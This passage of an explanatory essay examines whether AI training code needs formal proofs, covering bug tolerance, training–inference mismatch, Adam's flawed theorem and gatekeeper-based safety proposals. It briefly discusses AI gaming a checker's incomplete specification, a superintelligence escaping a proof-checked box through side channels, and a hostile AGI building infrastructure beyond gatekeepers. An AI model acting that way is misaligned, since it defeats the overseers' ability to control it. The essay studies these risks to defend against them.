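The best objection is that, by the dialogue's own arithmetic, removing a rare flaw is wasted effort if nothing searches for it, because the system never encounters it. Training isn't designed to find the inputs on which a derivative is wrong, but it does search for ways to reduce the loss, so the security argument is strongest for errors in the objective. Certigrad's main theorem doesn't cover those errors, although its proofs about rewriting the loss would catch the sign error.

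The argument is also weaker for familiar software. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the security professional asks how novel the system is, and accepts that a careful programmer can build a simple system from standard defences and well-tested parts. Much of a training system is standard, but Wen and colleagues point out that each new language model introduces new kinds of layer that few training runs have used.

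A reader who had worked for a consulting company objected in a comment on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* that businesses knowingly accept some fraud. Losses from fraud are a tiny share of their costs, so they take moderate precautions and decline the elaborate ones that security experts would like. The reader said this would be a mistake only if the number and power of fraudsters were about to increase suddenly, and asked whether that was the case. In machine learning, the optimisation becomes more powerful with each generation of models, so a bug that has done little harm so far could do more later.

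## The view that proofs belong on outputs and surrounding software

Shah and the developers of Certigrad disagreed about whether to prove the code that trains a network. Other researchers would leave that code unproved and prove properties of the AI's outputs or of the conventional software around it. Conventional software is well suited to proofs because, like Bloch's binary search, it doesn't usually compensate for its own errors.

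### Checking the output of an untrusted system

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose a user asks an AI for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Finding them takes searching, but a few lines of code can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. If a bug in training makes the AI worse at such problems, the checker rejects more answers and the user waits longer, but no wrong answer gets past the checker. If the AI's accuracy drops from 90% to 60%, the average number of attempts it needs rises from about 1.1 to about 1.7.

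This protection works only if the AI has no way to affect anything except through the checker. The checker must also be correct, which makes it a good candidate for a proof, and the specification must be complete. If the programmer forgets to require that both numbers exceed 1, the checker will accept 1 × 8,051. An AI trained to find real factors will rarely give that answer, even if a bug has made it less accurate, but an AI rewarded for any answer that passes may learn to give it every time. Checking outputs therefore protects better against errors in the update than against errors in the objective.

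In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches human experts at almost any task. They point out that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions. People could therefore require an AI to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, even if nobody understands how the AI works. Omohundro calls the program that checks these proofs a gatekeeper, because an action goes ahead only if its proof is valid. He and Tegmark claim that building provably safe systems is the only way to guarantee control of AGI, a much stronger claim than that such checks would help.

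### Turning a network into a verified program

Tegmark has also proposed replacing the network with an ordinary program before anyone relies on it. Developers would train the network, work out what it had learned, rewrite that as a program, and prove the program correct. If a network had learned to add binary numbers, for example, the extracted program might be the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying. A proof could then cover numbers far longer than any in the training data. A bug in the training code could keep the network from yielding a useful program, but an incorrect program still couldn't be proved correct.

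The extraction step depends on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights how it computes its answers. Tegmark and Omohundro expect progress in this field and in automated theorem proving to make provably safe systems increasingly routine. The proposal suits addition, which has a short algorithm and an exact definition, but people often use neural networks for tasks that have neither. Nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a cat, so even if we fully understood how a cat recogniser worked, we would have no specification to prove it against.

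### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, gives a general framework for proofs about an AI's effects. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. A world model describes how the AI's surroundings behave, a safety specification states what must not happen there, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. One form of guarantee is an upper limit on the probability of harm:

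P(the AI violates the specification, according to the world model) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number, and an absolute guarantee would make it zero.

Suppose an AI controls the flow of water into a 100-litre tank, and the specification forbids an overflow. According to the world model, people draw between 2 and 5 litres a minute. The gauge reads 60 litres and is accurate to within 2. The AI proposes to let in 5 litres a minute for ten minutes. In the worst case, the tank starts at 62 litres, people draw only 2 litres a minute, and the level reaches 62 + 10 × (5 − 2) = 92 litres, so the verifier accepts the plan. If the AI proposed letting in 6 litres a minute instead, the worst case would be 102 litres and the verifier would reject the plan, although with average use the level would reach only about 85 litres.

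This world model leaves out the plumbing, the weather and the reasons people want water. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* doesn't require a complete model, because the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where people use the system. It says the model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification and, if feasible, err on the side of caution by allowing for more possibilities than can occur. Some safe plans then fail verification, which is the same drawback that verifiers have when they carry wide ranges through a network.

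The guarantee fails if something happens that the model rules out. If the outlet blocks, nobody can draw water, and the approved plan could bring the level to 112 litres. The developers could add blockages to the model and assume that at most one ten-minute period in a million has one. The guarantee then becomes a one-in-a-million limit on the chance of an overflow. But that limit is only as reliable as the assumed blockage rate, which someone has to estimate from experience.

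### Dickson's objections

In 2024 Andrew Dickson published a detailed criticism of both papers. His main objection was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could derive what will happen. He added that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, so someone would probably have produced one if such proofs were practical.

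Dickson's example of what verification can do is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to make sure the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

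Dickson also thought the most serious threats were too complex to model. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss machines that make DNA, and he argued that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has around 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is even harder to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when it is shown out of context. A verifier would have to predict who will see the photograph and what they will believe.

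A simulation also needs an accurate starting point. Dickson pointed to a project in which Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. The framework paper mentions the problem of initial conditions in a footnote, but Dickson complained that the paper offers no solution.

His last objection was that even if a proof about a DNA synthesiser is valid, a buyer can't easily tell whether their machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine it runs on at all.

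### How well the replies meet the objections

Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete set of rules for everyday purposes, since the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience. Another participant was willing to bet against this. He noted that engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and that nobody could predict the details of how water freezes from quantum theory alone, without experiments on water. A third participant agreed with Omohundro on the physics, but thought that simulating even an oxygen nucleus from its quarks was far beyond today's supercomputers. He probably agreed with the sceptics about formal verification.

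Omohundro may be right about the laws of physics, but that doesn't help a verifier that can't calculate their consequences. His better reply is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify. Chip designers, for example, follow strict rules so that their chips behave as intended, and nobody has to simulate every atom. This reply works for machines that people build, but not for human bodies or societies, which nobody designed to be predictable.

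The same distinction appears in the argument about DNA. In early 2025, commenting on Nora Ammann's defence of the framework, Omohundro replied to a similar objection from Hatfield-Dodds. He said that a biosafety board would list the allowed sequences, and the proof would show that the machine can't make any others. He and Tegmark, he said, had never wanted a program to work out which sequences are safe. Comparing a sequence with a list requires no biology, so this answers the objection about simulating bodies. But the proof then doesn't cover the board's judgment, and scientists must wait for the board before making anything new. The reply also applies to only one of the two papers. As Dickson noted, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses proving that the risk of harm from a given sequence stays below a limit, and such a proof does need a model of the harm.

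The framework partly answers the objection about initial conditions by allowing for ranges. The verifier in the tank example didn't need the exact level, because it could assume the highest level consistent with the gauge. This works when a few measurable quantities determine the outcome and errors in them stay small. For a virus in a human body, the range of possible initial conditions would be so wide that the verifier would reject almost everything.

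Omohundro conceded to Hatfield-Dodds that proofs about the weights of large language models are unlikely to be practical, which is why both papers rely on gatekeepers. He also denied that proofs make safety easy, but argued that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI will find and exploit its flaws. This is the same as the argument from computer security, and it is why he wants proofs of everything an AI could attack, including hardware and cryptography.

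A participant who favoured verified code saw a gap in this plan. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. It is far harder to prove that the program won't trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database through a series of innocent-looking requests, because the proof would need a description of everything the program might affect. Omohundro's answer is to verify the database too, but until people have replaced most existing software, a harmless-looking output can still do damage elsewhere.

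Another participant objected that a hostile AGI could build its own infrastructure underground or in space, where it would face no gatekeeper. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. His long-term plan requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expected the years before it exists to be the most dangerous.

Omohundro was right to expect rapid progress in theorem proving. In 2024 he reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in less than a week. But Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted that it would soon help much with world models and specifications, and progress on theorems is little evidence about that.

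### Dougherty's narrower proposal

In 2021, Dougherty doubted that experts in formal verification could help prevent an AI catastrophe, but he later argued for a more limited use of formal verification. He accepts that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong about the world.

He is most interested in pure functions, programs such as data compressors whose results depend only on their inputs and that change nothing else. He doesn't think anyone can write a specification of human values that would survive a powerful AI's attempts to exploit it, and he has similar doubts about mechanical engineering. By this standard, it is reasonable to try to prove that a sequence is on Omohundro's list of allowed sequences, but not that the sequence is safe.

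Dougherty also gives up on proofs about the networks themselves. He considers a 2024 project by Gross and colleagues close to a negative result. They tried to find short proofs about small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Even on a toy problem, the computation a proof required grew almost with the cube of the network's width. At that rate, a proof about a network 100 times as wide would require nearly a million times as much computation.

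The remaining target for proofs is the software around the AI. A researcher who works on controlling untrusted AI told Dougherty that his survival plan depended heavily on SSH, a standard program for logging in to remote computers, and asked Dougherty to make sure it wasn't broken. Dougherty would also build a box in which an AI can affect the world only by submitting code with a proof that the code meets a human-written specification. He thinks a superintelligence could probably still escape through a side channel that the proof doesn't model, such as information leaked through timing. He is betting that AI will become extremely good at writing proofs before it becomes that dangerous. He therefore treats proofs as one imperfect layer of defence among several, whereas Omohundro has told him that he would rather close the gap between the specification and the world.

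Dougherty's newer position fits his older one better than it might seem, because his 2021 analysis left out information security, where he now expects proofs to be useful. Shah had also accepted that formal verification could be valuable in cybersecurity, so the narrow version of the third view is compatible with his argument about training code.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme based on the guaranteed safe approach. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) describes the original aim of using advanced AI to build gatekeepers that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. Each gatekeeper would serve one application, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials.

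ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. It had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the necessary machine learning. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he stopped this part because AI was improving faster than he expected, and ordinary commercial models would probably soon have many of the same abilities. The agency moved the money to tools for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. It also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish.

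Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser. In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that another reason for the change is that countries have become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. ARIA's web page for the programme, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, adds that fast progress has disproved the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from general release. This weakens the argument that bugs in training wouldn't matter if every output were checked, because a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from an AI whose owner runs it without one.

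The programme now concentrates on protecting society against such systems, starting with cybersecurity. In its call for proposals, ARIA (2026) argues that a proof confines a system's behaviour to its specification and so rules out entire classes of attack. The best precedent Ammann cites is HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

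ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. According to the ARIA essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, teams will work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their goals. Further teams can apply for £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA presents the projects as a test of whether AI can make such proofs practical for production software. The programme ends in late 2027.

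Ammann's plan leaves some of Dickson's objections open. One problem she lists as unsolved is how to give outsiders good reason to believe that a proof describes the system they actually have. She also expects that as AI agents write more of the proofs, people will have to put more of their trust in the specifications and assumptions, which they must still audit. Metz reports the same difficulty at companies that use AI and Lean to verify ordinary software, because someone must first define how the software should behave, and designers can't foresee everything users will do.

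Ammann assumes that AI agents can help a great deal without anyone trusting them blindly, but acknowledges that how much they help depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A checker can reject a false proof from a badly trained agent. But if the same agent helps write the specification, the checker cannot detect errors in the specification, so errors in the agent's training matter again.

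## How far training corrects errors in its own code

Shah's argument against proving training code correct depends on the assumption that most bugs make a network only somewhat worse at its task. The mathematics of gradient descent supports this assumption for a large group of bugs, and experiments with deliberately faulty training mostly support it too. The main exception is reinforcement learning, where researchers since 2025 have traced collapsed training runs to differences in rounding.

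### The descent condition

Training moves the weights θ against the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Suppose a bug makes the program compute some other list of numbers, g, so that it moves the weights to θ − ηg, where η is the step size. For a tiny step, the loss changes by about −η∇L·g, so it falls if the inner product ∇L·g, the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, is positive.

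Real steps aren't tiny, and the slope changes along the way. Assume that the loss is smooth, in the sense that moving the weights by a distance d changes the gradient by at most Md, for some constant M. By the end of the step the weights have moved a distance η|g|, so the slope along the path has changed by at most Mη|g|². Adding up this worst case over the whole step gives

L(θ − ηg) ≤ L(θ) − η ∇L·g + ½Mη²|g|²

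The helpful term is proportional to η and the harmful one to η², so the helpful term is larger if the step is small enough. The descent condition is that ∇L·g is positive, which means that g lies within 90° of the true gradient. When this condition holds, any step size below 2∇L·g/(M|g|²) lowers the loss.

The angle φ between g and the true gradient ∇L also affects how fast the loss falls. With the best step size, the bound guarantees that the loss drops by at least |∇L|²cos²φ/(2M). An error of 45° halves this guaranteed drop, 60° leaves a quarter of it, and 80° leaves about 3%. But the condition covers only one step at a time. Training can still stall far from a minimum if the angle approaches 90°, or if g shrinks to zero where the true gradient doesn't.

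### A wrong derivative that still works

The faulty softplus derivative from Selsam and colleagues meets the condition in a small example. Suppose a network has one weight w, its output is softplus(w), and the output should be 2. The loss is ½(softplus(w) − 2)², and its gradient is

(softplus(w) − 2) × eʷ/(1 + eʷ)

The faulty program replaces the last factor with 1/(1 + eʷ). Both factors are positive for every w, so the faulty gradient always has the right sign. It is zero only where the true gradient is zero, at w ≈ 1.85. Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 1, the two programs give these values:

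| Steps | w with the true derivative | w with the wrong derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| 20 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| 40 | 1.85 | 1.85 |

Both programs take the same first step because their derivatives are equal at zero. Near the solution, the correct derivative is 0.86 and the wrong one is 0.14, so the faulty program needs about 40 steps to get as close as the correct one gets in six.

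The starting point matters a lot, though. From w = 10, the correct program moves w by 8 in its first step and lands near 2. The faulty program moves it by 0.0004, because 1/(1 + e¹⁰) is only about 0.000045. To a developer, the same bug would look like slow learning in the first run and no learning in this one.

In a larger network, the bug multiplies each unit's error signal by a different positive number. For one training example and the weights leading into the last softplus layer, every entry of the gradient keeps its sign, so the inner product with the correct gradient stays positive. In earlier layers, the program adds the distorted signals together using positive and negative weights, and some of the sums can have the wrong sign. Averaging over a batch of examples can also produce wrong signs. A large network may well still learn, but the inner product is no longer guaranteed to be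 positive.

### Errors in the objective

The descent condition takes the loss as given, so it does not help when the loss itself is wrong, as with the sign error in the variational autoencoder. The correct penalty on a mean μ is ½μ², whose gradient is μ, so each step of size η multiplies μ by 1 − η. With the wrong sign, the penalty is −½μ² and each step multiplies μ by 1 + η. If μ starts at 1 and η is 0.1, then after 50 steps the correct program has reduced μ to 0.005 and the faulty one has increased it to 117. In a complete autoencoder, the reconstruction loss also affects the means, so the growth may not be this steady.

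The faulty step has an inner product of −μ² with the true gradient of the intended penalty and violates the descent condition every time. A test that compares the gradient with the coded loss would still pass, because the step is exactly right for the penalty in the code. Longer training makes this error worse, whereas it removes nearly all the effect of the softplus bug when w starts at zero.

An error in the update can also violate the condition, for instance by reversing the whole gradient. The developer can easily notice this because the recorded loss rises, whereas with an error in the objective the recorded loss falls as expected.

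### Training with random feedback

One experiment on wrong gradients comes from neuroscience. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, sends the output error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Neurons in the brain probably can't do this, because each would need to know the strength of connections further along. In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016), Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues replaced the backward weights with fixed random numbers, which would be a serious bug in ordinary training code.

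If e is the output error and W holds the forward weights of the last layer, backpropagation sends the signal Wᵀe to the layer before. The modified program sends Be, where B is random. Lillicrap and colleagues' condition for learning is that eᵀWBe is positive on average, so the two signals lie within 90° of each other. This is the descent condition applied to the hidden layer.

At first the angle is about 90°, because B is unrelated to W, and the feedback is useless. In the paper's experiments the angle then shrank, although B never changed, because W adapted to B. A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows how this happens. Let the input and the target both be 1, with a first weight of 0, a second weight of −0.2, a feedback weight of +1 and a step size of 0.1. Backpropagation would lower the first weight, because the second is negative. The random feedback wrongly raises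 it, and the error grows from 1 to 1.056 over four steps. But raising the first weight makes the hidden unit's output positive, so the correct rule for the second weight raises that weight as well. The error falls from the fifth step on, and after seven steps the second weight is positive, so the feedback has the right sign.

Lillicrap and colleagues tested random feedback on handwritten digits. Averaged over 20 runs, backpropagation got 2.4% of the test images wrong and random feedback got 2.1% wrong. When they also deleted half of the forward weights W and feedback weights B at random, the error with random feedback was 2.4%. In a simple linear network, random feedback reduced the loss as fast as backpropagation did, even though the angle between the two methods' error signals never reached zero.

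A bug would be this harmless only under favorable conditions. In these experiments, the last layer still learned by the correct rule, and B stayed fixed. If a program drew a new B at every step, W would have no fixed matrix to align with. According to *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates*, random feedback also works well in shallow networks but gets worse as layers are added, though rescaling each layer's outputs brought it close to backpropagation for certain designs.

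### Overwritten updates and coarse numbers

Engineers also accept errors in the update to save time. In Hogwild, a method from 2011, several processors change the same weights without waiting for one another. If two of them read a weight of 1.0, and one subtracts 0.1 while the other subtracts 0.2, the weight may end up at 0.9 or 0.8 instead of 0.7. Losing an update slows training but doesn't reverse it. Such collisions are rare when each update changes only a few weights.

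Low-precision arithmetic is a more common compromise. Most large language models train in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight bits for the exponent and seven for the digits. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that BF16 became standard anyway because it covers the same range of sizes as the 32-bit format, so very small gradients don't turn into zero. The older FP16 format has ten bits for the digits, so it is eight times as precise, but its range is so narrow that programs have to multiply the loss by a large number before computing gradients and divide the gradients by it afterwards.

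Coarse rounding can erase a weight update. In BF16, adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 gives 1, and training can repeat that step any number of times without changing the weight. Developers therefore usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate, and use BF16 only for the most compute-intensive arithmetic.

Dirhoussi, Gallouédec and colleagues (2026), in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL*, explain why ordinary language-model training tolerates the remaining errors. The loss is an average over many tokens (words or pieces of words), and rounding adds a small error to each token's contribution. Most of these errors cancel because they are positive roughly as often as negative. The training text is also fixed in advance, so one bad step doesn't spoil the data for the next. In their experiments, leaving aside one complication of reinforcement learning,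 the angle between the clean and distorted gradients was less than about 18° (a cosine above 0.95). By the bound above, that reduces the guaranteed progress per step by at most a tenth.

### Deliberately seeded bugs

Researchers chose to test random feedback and rounding because training might survive them, so a fairer test would use mistakes that programmers really make. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) derives 35 kinds of artificial bug from three earlier collections of real faults in neural network programs. Its tool inserts 24 of these into a program before training, including errors in the update, such as a bad choice of optimiser or starting weights, and errors in the objective, such as wrong labels or the wrong loss function.

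Because results vary from run to run, the tool trains the original program 20 times and the faulty one 20 times and compares their accuracy. It counts a bug as detected ("killed") if the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level and at least half as large as the typical variation between runs. A bug counts as trivial if it spoils the network's answers on at least 90% of the training examples.

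Humbatova and colleagues seeded bugs in five neural network systems and found that most were detectable and not trivial. The typical seeded bug therefore does measurable harm without destroying the network, as one would expect from graceful degradation. But their method makes this result more likely. They left out every fault that inevitably crashes the program, and many of the bugs have an adjustable strength, such as the share of the training data to delete. They counted a kind of bug as detectable if it made a difference at any strength they tried, even if only at an extreme one.

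With twenty runs on each side, the test would also miss a half-point loss of accuracy about two times in three. Detecting a loss that small reliably takes about 63 runs on each side. Failing the test is good evidence that a bug does harm, but training may not have corrected a bug that passes.

Real programs can also have several errors at once. *DeepCrime* makes one change at a time, but *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2024) points out that the real faults in its benchmarks can combine several changes. Training might tolerate either a wrong activation function or a badly chosen step size but fail with both, because the descent condition requires a smaller step when the direction is more wrong.

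### Why reinforcement learning is less forgiving

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a question and a program scores them. Training then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. Because the model trains on its own output, an update that fails to improve the model also fails to improve the next batch of training data, and the effects of a small fault can build up over successive updates.

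Researchers knew from experience that this kind of training is fragile. Burda and Edwards, whose account Liu reprints, saw their game-playing agent improve noticeably every time they fixed a bug. Their favourite bug filled an array with zeros, so the program treated the score as continuing from one game to the next. They found it only because the agent's estimates of its future score looked suspiciously periodic.

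The clearest evidence now comes from what researchers call the training–inference mismatch, a fault that doesn't come from a mistake in the usual sense. Generating a language model's answers is slow, so developers use one program built for speed to generate them and another to compute gradients. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and use different low-level code, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

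The mismatch between the program that samples a model's answers and the program that trains the model is usually tiny. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example in which a model begins its answer to a maths problem with "The problem states that there exist real numbers". The two programs nearly agree on almost every word, but after "states" the sampling program produced "that", while the training program ranked a colon and a line break highest.

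To measure the effect, the same paper introduces VeXact, a sampling program that matches the training program bit for bit. It uses the same code for each operation and always adds numbers in the same order. In one experiment, a model with 30 billion weights trained on maths problems, once with VeXact and once with the popular sampling program vLLM. With vLLM, the model improved until step 280, after which its reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 in training and from 0.293 to 0.067 on a separate set of problems. With VeXact, the rewards kept rising, to 0.753 and 0.534. Because the runs differed only in the mismatch, this is strong evidence that it caused the decline, at least for mathematics, the only subject tested.

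The decline could also go unnoticed for a long time. In one vLLM run, which trained a smaller model with the widely used method GRPO, the reward dropped from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps. Throughout, the usual measures of how much each update changed the model looked much the same as in the healthy run.

### A more exact program that learned less

Dirhoussi and colleagues studied the failure in a task so simple that any working method should solve it within a few steps. A small model gets a higher reward for a shorter answer, so it should learn to stop immediately. They varied the precision of the arithmetic in each program:

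| Training arithmetic | Sampling arithmetic | Step size | Did it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 32-bit | BF16 | 0.000001 | No |
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 0.000001 | Yes |
| 32-bit | BF16 | 0.00001 | Yes |
| FP16 | FP16 | 0.000001 | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in that the second run computed its gradients more accurately, yet the second run failed. The model in the first run learned even though the sampling program used a very coarsely rounded copy of its weights. In 100 steps of this size, only weights smaller than about 0.026 can change in that copy.

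Dirhoussi and colleagues traced the failure to clipping, a safeguard in GRPO. GRPO divides a token's current probability by its probability at the time of sampling. If this ratio exceeds 1.2 for a token in a good answer, GRPO sets that token's gradient to zero, because the model is presumed to have moved far enough already. A difference of 0.25 between the two programs' log-probabilities gives a ratio of e^0.25, or 1.28, so a token can be clipped even if the model hasn't changed, which they call phantom clipping. By the third step, when the model had barely changed, the mismatched run was clipping 13.5% of tokens, compared with 1% in the matched run.

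To test the explanation, they raised the limit so far that it never applied, and the model learned despite the rounding differences. It also learned when they removed the differences from the ratio and kept the 32-bit gradients. Training had therefore failed because the limit turned small errors into zeros, and the gradient errors alone were tolerable.

Phantom clipping can't explain every decline, because the 30-billion-weight model declined under REINFORCE, an older method that doesn't clip. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* proposes another mechanism, in which the gradient improves the network as the training program computes it, but some of that improvement doesn't carry over to the network as the sampling program computes it. In an experiment on the first ten steps of training a small model, 17.3% of tokens became less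 likely when they should have become more likely, or the reverse, compared with none when using VeXact.

Rounding here acts like an error in the objective as well as in the update. Training improves the network as the training program runs it, but users and the next round of training get the network as run by the program that serves the model. Qi and colleagues note that, in deployment, the best weights for the training program may not be the best for the serving program.

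### Remedies

Qi and colleagues proposed the simplest remedy, returning to FP16 in both programs. They tested it on 1,460 maths questions that their starting model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should eventually get nearly all of them right. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73% in one software library and 84% in another before collapsing. In FP16, the training accuracy reached 99%. The extra digits mattered because small differences build up over a long answer, and FP16 made the mismatch for whole answers about 24 times smaller. Very large models might exceed FP16's narrow range, but Qi and colleagues consider this a solvable engineering problem.

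*Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that the mismatch changes during training rather than being a fixed property of the arithmetic, and that halving the step size at intervals keeps it at a safe level. This is compatible with the FP16 results, since Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before every collapse. By then, one program could give a token a probability near 0 while the other, with identical weights, gave it a probability near 1.

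The mismatch between the sampling and training programs can be small on average and still cause a collapse. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a few tokens, or even one, often set it off. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and only about 0.01 in the training program, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the answer differ by about 0.001. Several remedies delayed the collapse by only a few steps, and the developers stopped it by filtering out the affected data.

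The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that in an ordinary network the differences stay small and look like rounding errors. In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding error can change which sub-networks are chosen, which changes everything computed afterwards. The argument for graceful degradation assumes that small errors have small effects, and this assumption fails when a model makes a hard choice between sub-networks.

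In principle there is an exact correction, which multiplies each token's gradient by k, its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the sampling program. Yu and colleagues write this as

k = p + (1 − p)e^ε

where p is the training program's probability and ε measures the disagreement between the programs. For ε = 1, a token with p = 0.99 gets a weight of 1.02, and a token with p = 0.1 gets 2.55. The correction is right on average, but a rare large ε produces an enormous weight. On their data, the bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as large with the exact correction as the corresponding bound without any correction. Being right on average is also all that Certigrad's theorem guarantees.

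Yu and colleagues therefore cap the weight at 1 + λ(1 − p), where λ is a constant chosen by the developer. The cap is tight for tokens the model is sure of and loose for the rest. Across three mixture-of-experts models and five sets of maths problems, this gave the best average results of the methods they compared. In their first version, the cap for tokens the model was very sure of was narrower than the precision of the stored probabilities, so it responded to rounding noise. Average accuracy was 29.0%, compared with 34.8% after they set a minimum width.

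All of these failures can happen without a wrong formula. In the simple task, the training program that failed was closer to the real-number mathematics than the one that worked, so a proof that it computed the right gradient would not have revealed the problem. The specification would also have had to require that the two programs agree. VeXact meets that requirement but loses some speed.

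## When the underlying mathematics is wrong

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced the most widely used method for training neural networks, along with a false theorem that the method converges. Other researchers published a counterexample in 2018, but developers kept using Adam. GPT-3 was trained with it, and Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained with a close variant called AdamW. Adam's success without a valid convergence proof makes it reasonable to question how useful one would have been.

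### Adam's convergence theorem

Plain gradient descent uses the same step size for every weight. Adam adjusts the step for each weight x by keeping two running averages, m of the recent gradients g and v of their squares:

mₜ = β₁mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₁)gₜ

vₜ = β₂vₜ₋₁ + (1 − β₂)gₜ²

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − αₜmₜ/√vₜ

Dividing by √v keeps a weight whose gradients are usually small moving at a reasonable speed. The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, so v mostly reflects the last thousand steps or so. In the theory, the step size αₜ shrinks over time.

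Kingma and Ba measured success by regret, the total loss over T steps minus the total loss of the best fixed weights. They claimed that for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Adam's regret grows no faster than √T, so the average regret per step shrinks to zero. Even a correct proof wouldn't have covered neural networks, because their losses aren't convex.

The proof works only if the effective step size, αₜ/√vₜ, never rises. For each step, the bound on the regret contains the term

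(xₜ − x\*)² × (√vₜ/αₜ − √vₜ₋₁/αₜ₋₁)

where x\* is the best fixed weight. Kingma and Ba replaced every squared distance with the largest possible one, after which the second factors add up to a simple total. This gives an upper bound only if none of those factors is negative. Suppose they are 3 and −2 and the squared distances are 4 and 0. The true sum is 12, but the supposed upper bound is 4 × (3 − 2) = 4. In Adam the factor can be negative, because v shrinks again after a large gradient has passed.

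### A problem on which Adam fails

The theorem itself is also false. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives a problem with a single weight x, limited to values between −1 and 1, on which Adam ends at the worst possible value. The loss is Cx in every third step and −x in the other two. For C = 3, the loss over three steps is 3x − x − x = x, so the best fixed value is x = −1 and the worst is x = 1.

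Reddi and colleagues set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here. Once v settles into a repeating pattern, x moves as follows, in multiples of the step size. The last column shows AMSGrad, their corrected method.

| Gradient | √v | Gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | −3 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.31 | +1 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | 1.04 | +1 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
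| Whole cycle | | −1 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

Only the gradient of 3 pushes x towards −1, but it also raises v at the same step, so Adam shrinks it to about the size of the other two. Those two push x the wrong way and together outweigh it. As a result, x drifts to 1, where the total loss per cycle is 2 higher than at −1. Over a whole cycle, Adam's movement violates the descent condition, although every gradient is correct.

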